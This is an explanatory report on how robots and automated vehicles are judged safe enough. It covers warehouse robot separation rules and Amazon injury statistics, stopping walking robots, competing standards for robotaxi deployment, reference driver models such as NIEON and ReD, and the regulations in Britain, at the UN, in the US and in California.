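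Robots can also stop less often if they predict a person's movement better. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, observe that standard separation filters cause unnecessary halts because they assume a person will keep moving at constant velocity. If a hand is approaching at 1 m/s but slowing at 2 m/s², it will travel 0.24 metres in the next 0.4 seconds, while the constant-velocity assumption predicts 0.4 metres. Their safety filter includes this deceleration when it predicts how close the person could get while the robot stops.

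In simulation and on a real robot arm, the robot strayed 63% less from its planned path with one version of the filter than with the other. It also avoided excessive evasive movements and kept throughput high. The 63% figure compares only these two versions, so it doesn't show how much faster the robot worked than with a standard filter. A person who is slowing down can speed up again, so the filter has to update its prediction quickly.

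Continuously recalculating the safety zone may save much more time. Bajrami and colleagues cite a controller by Scalera and colleagues that uses the robot's dynamics to plan the quickest possible stop. It cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed zone, and by up to 26.5% compared with a similar method that also adjusted its zone. These are best-case results with idealised information about the person's position. Real factories have blocked views and awkwardly placed sensors, so the 9% gain in the two working cells is probably a better guide to what a company can achieve by changing only its zones.

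### Amazon's robots

Amazon has used both fences and open floors. Its older drive units slide under shelves and carry them to workers at stations around the edge of a fenced area. Workers who had to go inside used to mark out a zone, and the traffic software would send robots around it. By 2019 Amazon was giving these workers vests with transmitters, which robots detect from a distance so that they can slow down and steer around the wearer. A vest closes less of the floor to robots than a marked zone does, but it protects only the person wearing it, so Amazon keeps the fence.

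Amazon's Proteus robot, introduced in 2022, works without a fence. Fortune (2025) says it resembles an oversized Roomba, carries bins of packages, and can work side by side with employees. It can go where fenced robots can't, but it has to slow or stop for people there. Comparisons of injury rates at robotic and conventional sites use data from 2016 to 2022, so they mainly cover fenced robots.

### Are robotic warehouses safer?

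Comparisons of Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses seem to conflict. An investigation by the news organisation Reveal, reported by Engadget, found that serious injuries were 50% more common at the robotic sites from 2016 to 2019. Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable injuries, which need more than first aid, and lost-time injuries, which keep someone off work. It attributes this to robots that reduce walking, bending and twisting.

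Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found that robotics was associated with 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. The study covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

Different definitions may explain much of the disagreement with Reveal. Burtch and colleagues counted injuries that made workers miss work, such as broken bones or bad falls, as severe. They counted sprains and strains that led only to lighter duties as non-severe. Reveal's "serious" injuries also included those that restricted what a worker could do. If conventional sites had 10 severe injuries and 33 non-severe ones, robotic sites would have 6 and 58 by Burtch and colleagues' percentages. The total would be about 50% higher, as Reveal found,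 even with fewer severe injuries.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the mix of injuries and how bad each type is. In this example, the robots reduce total harm only if a severe injury is more than six times as bad as a non-severe one. The difference may not always be that large, because a back strain that never causes a missed day of work can still hurt for years.

Amazon's 2022 comparison covers a later period, and its sites may have improved by then. But the company gives no figures for the gap between robotic and conventional sites, and neither its comparison nor Reveal's allows for differences in the goods the sites handle or the people they employ.

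### Injuries without a collision

A person who picks goods in a conventional warehouse spends much of the shift walking between shelves. If each item takes 27 seconds of walking and nine seconds of reaching, lifting and scanning, the worker handles 100 items an hour. If robots bring the shelves to the worker, the walking disappears and the rate can rise to 400. The worker's back and shoulders then make the same movements four times as often and lose the rest that walking gave them.

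Those rates match the ones Reveal reported for Amazon's conventional and robotic sites, according to Carrier Management (2020). Kathleen Fagan, a medical officer at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), told Reveal that injuries would increase if robots made people lift or move products faster. Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to the faster pace. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that the increase was especially sharp around Prime Day and the winter holidays. This supports their explanation, because the pace of work rises with orders even though the robots are there all year.

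Some workers also said on online forums that the robotic sites were less physically exhausting. This is consistent with the injury data, because a job can involve less walking and lifting but put more strain on one part of the body.

*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff, describes Project Elderwand, an internal Amazon study of lower-back injuries among pickers in robotic warehouses. The study put the upper limit at 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. Pickers averaged 2,398 items per shift, and some sites exceeded 3,000.

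The study estimated that keeping to the limit would reduce the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1%. That figure is uncertain because it equals the percentage reduction in items, from 2,398 to 1,940, and so seems to assume that risk falls in proportion to the number of picks. The study also estimated that injury risk rises by 0.7% to 0.9% for every 100 extra items, which would mean the same reduction lowers risk by only 3% to 4%. The extra labor is easier to calculate. Amazon would need about 24% more picking hours to handle the same number of items.

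Project Elderwand proposed software that would stop assigning work to anyone who exceeded the limit and tell them to take a break. Amazon didn't adopt it, telling the committee that the software couldn't enforce the limit. The committee replied that Amazon could have reduced the rates it expected of workers instead. The committee's argument is stronger, because a fault in the software is not evidence against the limit. But the two estimates of the benefit were so different that Amazon also had reason to want a proper trial. The planned test was too small to measure injuries.

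### Amazon's reply

Amazon rejects the committee's main argument. It says that if speed caused injuries, they should have risen as its deliveries got faster. Instead, its American recordable injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, and its lost-time rate fell by 75%. It attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers and removing steps from the supply chain.

That explanation weakens the argument it is meant to support. If deliveries got faster because goods travelled shorter distances, delivery speed is a poor measure of how fast pickers worked. The two injury figures could even fit the pattern Burtch and colleagues found. If lost-time injuries made up more than about 37% of recordable injuries in 2019, the rate of the other, less serious injuries must have risen, because the total rate fell by only 28%.

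Amazon's legal results are stronger evidence in its favour. After six weeks of testimony, a judge in Washington state ruled that the state's safety regulator had not established that the pace of work was hazardous, and the ruling survived an appeal. Federal regulators later withdrew all but one of their ergonomic citations in a settlement, according to Amazon. Regulators either didn't prove their cases or chose not to pursue them, so these outcomes don't establish what pace is safe.

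Amazon reports that its overall rate of recordable injuries worldwide fell 43% in the six years to 2025. But the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, calculated in *Failure to Deliver* (2025) that Amazon's serious injury rate in 2024 was still nearly twice that of the rest of the American warehouse industry.

Better workstations can reduce strain without slowing anyone down. Amazon says its software now directs people to pick and store more goods between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5%. If strain is proportional to the number of lifts, workers could handle about 5% more items at the same strain, but that can't make up for a doubled pick rate. The separation formula doesn't limit this strain either, because it has no term for how fast a robot makes people work.

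### Why a walking robot can't just switch off

For a robot arm or a wheeled robot, the simplest emergency stop is to cut the power to the motors and apply the brakes. But a two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

A falling robot is far more dangerous than the contact that force limits allow. A 60 kg robot 1.7 metres tall releases roughly 500 joules as it topples, compared with less than two joules for the blow to the chest in the earlier example. Its head reaches the floor at about 25 km/h.

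The robot can instead stay powered and take another step or two before standing still or kneeling, but this takes longer. If a robot walking at 1 m/s needs one second to stop, the separation formula gives a distance of about 2.7 metres, compared with 1.19 metres for the robot that stopped in 0.3 seconds. If it might still fall over, the operator has to add its height, which brings the distance to nearly 4.4 metres. The emergency stop also depends on the balancing software, which is much harder to verify than a brake.

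Existing standards don't deal with these hazards. The proposal for a new ISO standard explains that ISO 3691-4 excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of robots that move around, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, doesn't apply to industrial sites. Companies were already using such machines when the proposal was written.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that actively keep their balance, whether on legs or wheels. It was a working draft in June 2025, and ISO listed it a year later as a committee draft under review. National standards bodies still have to vote on it before publication. In the meantime, an operator can keep walking robots behind a fence, but this prevents them from working beside people, one of the main reasons to give a robot legs.

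## How safe must a vehicle be before it is deployed?

Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but California barred the cars from freeways in November 2026. Whether a vehicle is safe enough depends on the standard, and regulators and researchers use at least five.

The loosest standard requires only that the vehicle be safer than the average driver. A stricter one compares it with a careful and competent driver, which excludes drunk, tired and distracted drivers from the benchmark. A positive balance of risk means that the roads become safer overall once the vehicles are in use. Absence of unreasonable risk means that no hazard remains that society would expect the developer to have removed, however safe the vehicle is on average. Near perfection usually means that the vehicle is several times safer than human drivers.

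*Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò et al., 2025) distinguishes between what people expect drivers to do, based on experience, and what they think drivers ought to do. A standard based on the average driver reflects what people expect, while one based on a careful driver reflects what they think drivers owe each other.

Suppose average drivers have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance, careful and competent drivers have 50, and an automated car has 70.

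| Standard | Test in this example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | Fewer than 100 crashes | Pass |
| As safe as a careful, competent driver | No more than 50 | Fail |
| Positive balance of risk | Fewer crashes in total after deployment | Pass if people travel as much as before; fail if cheap rides raise travel by half, to 105 crashes |
| No unreasonable risk | No hazard left that the developer could reasonably remove | Fail if five crashes come from a known fault that an update would fix |
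| Near perfection | No more than 10 | Fail |

A car with 30 crashes has fewer than the careful driver, but if it sometimes drives into lanes where people are working, a regulator may still call that risk unreasonable. California took roughly this position on Waymo.

None of these standards measures performance. A car that never exceeded 15 km/h might meet all five and still delay traffic on every street it used. Unless another rule limits the delay a car may cause, a stricter safety standard gives developers a reason to make their cars more cautious.

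### Deploy early or wait?

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model for comparing early deployment of automated cars with later deployment. The user enters how fast driving will grow, how safe ordinary cars will become, how quickly people will adopt automated cars and how much more people will travel once they do. The user also enters how safe the automated cars are at first, how fast they improve, and whether older ones can receive the improvements. The model calculates deaths per year with and without automated cars from these inputs, but doesn't predict the inputs themselves.

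*The Enemy of Good*, by Kalra and Groves, uses 500 possible futures to compare allowing autonomous vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting never led to fewer deaths. At best the totals were about equal, and at worst waiting led to over half a million more. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes one pair of futures in detail.

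| | Start at 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Automated cars do 80% of US driving | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Very little of the difference comes from the initial 10%. Suppose 40,000 Americans a year would die on the roads if people did all the driving.

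| Share of driving that is automated | Safety advantage | Lives saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 200 |
| 80% | 10% | 3,200 |
| 80% | 90% | 28,800 |

The early start saves more lives because it reaches the level in the last row sooner. The difference of 520,000 lives equals the number saved in about 18 years at that level, which is close to the 20 years between the starting dates.

The result therefore depends on how much a strict standard delays the cars, which depends on whether they can improve without wide use. Kalra and Groves argue that the software learns from varied roads and weather, so a large fleet improves faster than a few test cars, and they considered rapid improvement without widespread deployment implausible. But if test fleets had reached the 90% level by 2025, and buyers had then adopted the cars over 30 years, as in the late-start future, automated cars would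 have done 80% of the driving by 2055. That is five years sooner than with the early start, and waiting would have caused few or no extra deaths.

Events since 2017 fit neither future well. Nobody sold such cars to the public in 2020. Waymo's reported drop in injury crashes came within 271 million miles, less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. So a developer can improve a car a great deal with a small fleet, at least on city streets the developer has mapped. But Waymo drove those miles on public roads, mostly among people who had no say in it. This record supports staged deployment better than it supports either of RAND's policies.

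### Objections to an early start

A model that counts only total deaths can justify deploying a car that is more dangerous than the average driver. If such a car were 10% more dangerous and did 5% of the driving for five years, it would cause about 1,000 extra deaths. If that experience brought the last row of the table forward by two weeks, it would prevent about as many deaths as the car had caused. Kalra and Groves never suggest allowing such a car, and hardly anybody would accept one, so most people must care about something besides the total.

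Fraade-Blanar and colleagues care about who bears the risk. Suppose automated cars cut deaths among people in cars from 60 to 30 but raise deaths among pedestrians from 20 to 30. Total deaths fall by a quarter, but deaths among pedestrians, who never chose to ride in the cars, rise by half. The researchers associate the positive balance of risk with utilitarianism, which judges a policy by its total effect. Their own account of good driving borrows from contractualism, which asks whether anyone affected could reasonably reject a principle. The pedestrians in this example could reasonably reject a principle that considers only total deaths.

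The usual reply is that pedestrians didn't choose the risk from human drivers either, and keeping safer cars off the road leaves them exposed to it. This is a good answer if the new cars are safer for pedestrians too, but not if they are safer on average but not for pedestrians. A regulator could exclude such cars by requiring that no group of road users end up worse off.

A more practical worry is losing public trust. RAND quotes Kalra's warning that a backlash after one crash "could grind the industry to a halt", which might lead to the most deaths of all. She thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Cruise's withdrawal after its San Francisco crash suggests her concern was justified, though regulators also accused the company of misrepresenting its safety. A company may still be able to deploy early and keep the public's trust if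 its fleet is small and it is open about its failures.

It is also doubtful that deployment reliably makes cars safer. Driving among the public reveals faults that testing missed, such as Waymo's trouble with school buses and freeway work zones, but in both cases violations continued after Waymo changed its software. RAND's argument holds only if developers fix faults as well as find them, and do so faster than the fleet grows. If a fault causes half as many dangerous events per mile but the fleet drives twice as many miles, the number of events stays the same.

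RAND discloses that Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, which develops automated vehicles, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work. Readers can judge the argument without deciding whether he or they did, because its main assumptions are explicit.

A threshold of 10% is also difficult to use because nobody could tell whether a car had reached it. Showing with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is 10% below the human rate would take roughly 25 billion miles of driving, about 90 times what Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. RAND acknowledges that no accepted method existed for judging when a car had passed a given threshold. A regulator who has to decide before deployment therefore needs some other evidence of competence.

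### Measuring competence with a model driver

A reference driver model is a mathematical description of how a competent person would respond to a dangerous situation. The tester puts the automated car and the model through the same simulated conflict. If the model avoids the crash and the car doesn't, the car fails the test.

UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021, applies this idea to systems that keep a car in its motorway lane. These systems must not cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. A collision counts as preventable if a simulated skilled and attentive driver would avoid it. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) compares RSS and three models connected with the regulation.

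They brake at very different times. Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s is behind a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s in the same lane, so the gap closes at 10 m/s.

In the simplest model, which comes from a clause about time to collision, the vehicle reacts in 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it travels 3.5 metres while reacting and 8.3 metres while braking. It can therefore wait until the gap is 11.8 metres and still just avoid a crash, and a system built to match the model can brake equally late.

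The regulation's careful and competent driver notices danger when the time to collision falls below two seconds, which in this case happens at 20 metres. It starts to brake 0.6 seconds later and takes about another 0.6 seconds to reach its full deceleration of 7.59 m/s². It avoids the vehicle with roughly five metres to spare. But if it always waited until two seconds before a collision to react, it would hit a stationary vehicle whenever it approached at much more than 60 km/h. The regulation's driver sets a standard for braking promptly and hard, but not for anticipating danger.

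Under RSS, the car would respond at about 75 metres, given the first set of example values used earlier for motorway following. RSS favours keeping enough distance to cope with the worst braking it allows for.

The Fuzzy Safety Model represents a driver who anticipates trouble. It calculates two measures of risk and starts to brake as soon as either rises above zero, gently if the risk is small. A system that imitates it slows earlier and more smoothly, but loses a little time when the danger would have passed without braking.

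The choice of model matters because none of them simply reproduces good driving. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite a test by Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman that compared models with recorded American driving. The careful and competent model generally responded later than people did, and the Fuzzy Safety Model generally responded earlier. A regulator who adopts the careful and competent model therefore sets an easier test than its name implies, while one who adopts the Fuzzy Safety Model requires more foresight than most drivers show.

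The way a test scenario is described also affects the result. De Gelder and Op den Camp took 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 cases of the vehicle ahead braking from drone recordings of German motorways. They simulated each with ten starting gaps, both as recorded and reduced to a few numbers, as the regulation does. For a cut-in, the regulation's version assumes that the other vehicle holds its speed along the road, although a real driver may brake while moving over. Such simplifications changed which simulations ended in failure, and how much depended on the manoeuvre, the model and the definition of failure. Descriptions with other parameters came closer to the recorded cases.

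### Waymo's model drivers

Waymo developed its own benchmark, NIEON, which is short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict." Waymo (2022) describes it as an ideal state for a human driver. The driver is never drunk or drowsy and never looks away, but still takes as long to react as a human would.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) tested this model and Waymo's system in reconstructions of fatal crashes, in the position of the driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move. In the 16 conflicts that Waymo's system entered, a small but difficult sample, it removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the model removed 84%. Waymo's system thus left less than half as much risk as an unusually attentive person would have. It also did better than the model in every simulated event.

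NIEON tests how quickly and effectively a car responds once a conflict has begun, but it measures little about how often the car gets into conflicts. Suppose a driver enters 100 conflicts and crashes in 8% of them, while an automated car enters 200 and crashes in 5%. The car responds better but has ten crashes to the driver's eight. Waymo's comparison after its car struck a child in Santa Monica had the same limitation, because it took the car's approach speed as given.

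According to Waymo (2026), NIEON mainly models when a person would react, whereas its newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), also models how they judge other people's intentions and whether they brake, swerve or do both. ReD can also represent a driver who slows down early to avoid a conflict. If Waymo uses it that way, the benchmark will assess how well a vehicle anticipates conflicts as well as how quickly it reacts.

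*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) sets out the research behind ReD. The simulated driver estimates other vehicles' positions and speeds from how large they appear and how fast they seem to grow, and doesn't detect very slow growth. It predicts many paths another vehicle might take, favouring those that follow the rules of the road until that vehicle breaks them. Events that don't fit the driver's current plan add to a running total of "surprise", and the driver makes a new plan when the total passes a threshold. It considers only a limited number of plans and takes 0.2 seconds to move its foot between pedals.

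The driver makes its own trade-off between caution and performance by scoring each plan on keeping up speed, staying in lane, avoiding harsh braking and steering, avoiding or softening collisions, and leaving a safety margin. Schumann and colleagues note that if the driver did not assume others mostly follow the rules, it would be overly cautious and might swerve away from cars that were only passing in the next lane.

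The researchers adjusted the model by hand to fit human behaviour in two types of conflict, then tested it unchanged on a third, in which a car turned right into its path at a junction. It reproduced people's typical reaction times to within about 0.2 seconds. It also reproduced human crashes, as in a test where an oncoming car drifted across the road at a medium angle. Most people in a driving simulator hit the car because they couldn't tell which way it would go, and the model crashed in 82.3% of its runs. When the researchers had the model evaluate ten times as many plans, its crash rate fell to 51.6%.

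This realism is useful for predicting what people will do, but it makes the model less suitable as a safety standard. A machine that can consider far more plans than a person can might do as well as the model in that test and still have crashes it was capable of avoiding. A lower crash rate in one scenario can also be misleading. A version of the model with no uncertainty about where the other car would go avoided every crash by steering left, but the swerve might have caused a crash if the oncoming car had returned to its lane.

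The evidence so far covers only conflicts with a single other vehicle. Waymo helped to design the model it uses to assess its own cars. However, it has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can check it. ReD is a collision benchmark, so it penalises a car for crashing where a person wouldn't, but not for taking twice as long to cross a junction.

### The rules in late 2026

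Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines two of the five standards. The government must write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The Act can't fully operate without detailed regulations, which ministers said in 2025 they planned to finish in the second half of 2027. They also planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

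The Act also covers obstruction, through existing traffic law. An automated vehicle commits an infraction if it does something that would be an offence for a human driver, and the regulator can then order the responsible company to put things right or pay a penalty. In Britain, it is already an offence to leave a vehicle where it causes unnecessary obstruction or to drive without reasonable consideration for others. But a car that only hesitates at every junction might never do anything serious enough to be an infraction.

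The new UN rules combine a different pair of standards. An automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence, and report serious events once the vehicles are in use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements. The draft does say that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Read literally, this is stricter than any of the five standards, though it doesn't cover crashes that others cause.

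The rules exist as matching texts under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1958 version of the rules is still in its six-month adoption period, and it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object. CTV News reports 62 members, so 13 objections would block it. The secretary of the UN working group expected it to enter into force in January 2027.

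The regulation prohibits unreasonable disruption to traffic, so obstruction is a fault in itself. How strict this rule is depends on guidance that countries were still revising in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The British proposal to count waiting at unprotected turns as normal is sensible, but without a figure for an acceptable delay, one authority could approve a hesitant car that another rejects. The regulation also works mainly through approval, so each country decides the penalties for a car that blocks a street.

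The United States is party to the 1998 agreement but not the 1958 one. NHTSA explains that under the 1998 agreement, each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and to report the reason if it finds it can't. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. American vehicle standards must by law be specific and objective, which suits a braking test better than a safety case. Manufacturers also certify their own vehicles.

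Sidley found no federal regulation of automated driving in force in March 2026. NHTSA announced in September 2025 that it would revise standards written for cars with drivers, such as those for windscreen wipers. These revisions would remove obstacles to new designs but wouldn't set a required level of driving safety. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

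For now, federal regulators rely largely on recalls, which deal with unreasonable risks to safety. A robotaxi that blocks traffic or delays people is covered only if it also creates such a risk. In December 2022, for instance, NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise cars that braked too hard or got stuck in the road, where others might hit them.

In California, a company needs separate DMV permits to test with a driver, to test without a driver and to deploy. It also needs permission from the state's utilities commission to carry paying passengers. The state sets no crash rate that a car must beat. A DMV rule from 2022, which Fraade-Blanar and colleagues quote, requires manufacturers to certify that their cars are designed to obey traffic law, except where breaking it is necessary for safety. If the cars prove dangerous, the DMV can suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise, or restrict it,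 as it did with Waymo's on freeways.

Of the four, California also has the most direct rules against obstruction. Besides the time limits for answering emergency crews and clearing an area, its 2026 rules let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations. State law already forbids drivers from stopping or driving so slowly that they block normal traffic, unless safety or the law requires it. Disputes will center on the safety exception, because an overcautious car always stops for something its software treats as a safety reason. To use the rule against needless stops, the state would have to judge them by the actual danger instead of by what the car detected.

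### Must riders' wish for speed yield to safety?

Passengers want to arrive quickly, so companies competing for them have a reason to make their vehicles drive faster. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) argues that safety has to come before speed when the two conflict. Its researchers reviewed more than 5,000 police-reported crashes, all serious enough to need a tow truck and an ambulance crew. They then imagined that every vehicle was automated, with perfect sensors and no drunk or sleeping drivers, but took the same risks as people.

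Only about a third of the crashes would have been avoided. Mistakes in seeing or noticing alone accounted for 23%, and incapacity for 10%. Planning and deciding errors, which include driving too fast for the conditions, following too closely and illegal manoeuvres, contributed to about 40%. A car that drove the way an impatient passenger wanted could repeat many of these errors.

The estimate probably understates the benefit of better sensors, because it doesn't count any crashes with several causes as preventable by them. It is still useful to compare with Waymo's injury crash rate, which was 81% below the human rate in the institute's 2026 study. The two figures measure different things, but a difference that large suggests that Waymo's cars also benefit from choosing speeds and gaps more carefully than people do, or from predicting better.

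The case for putting safety first is strong for speeding, because the passenger saves little time and other people bear most of the risk. Driving ten kilometres at 60 km/h instead of 50 saves two minutes. Suppose a child runs into the road and two cars, one at each speed, brake equally hard from the same point. If the slower car stops just in time, the faster one hits the child at about 33 km/h.

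The case for caution is weaker when the caution protects hardly anyone, because passengers can switch to other cars. Suppose robotaxis have 19 crashes over a distance in which human drivers have 100, and driving more slowly would reduce the 19 to 15. If more than about 5% of passengers then went back to ordinary cars, there would be more than 19 crashes in total. A speed limit for all robotaxi companies would keep passengers from switching to a faster competitor, but they could still choose to drive themselves.
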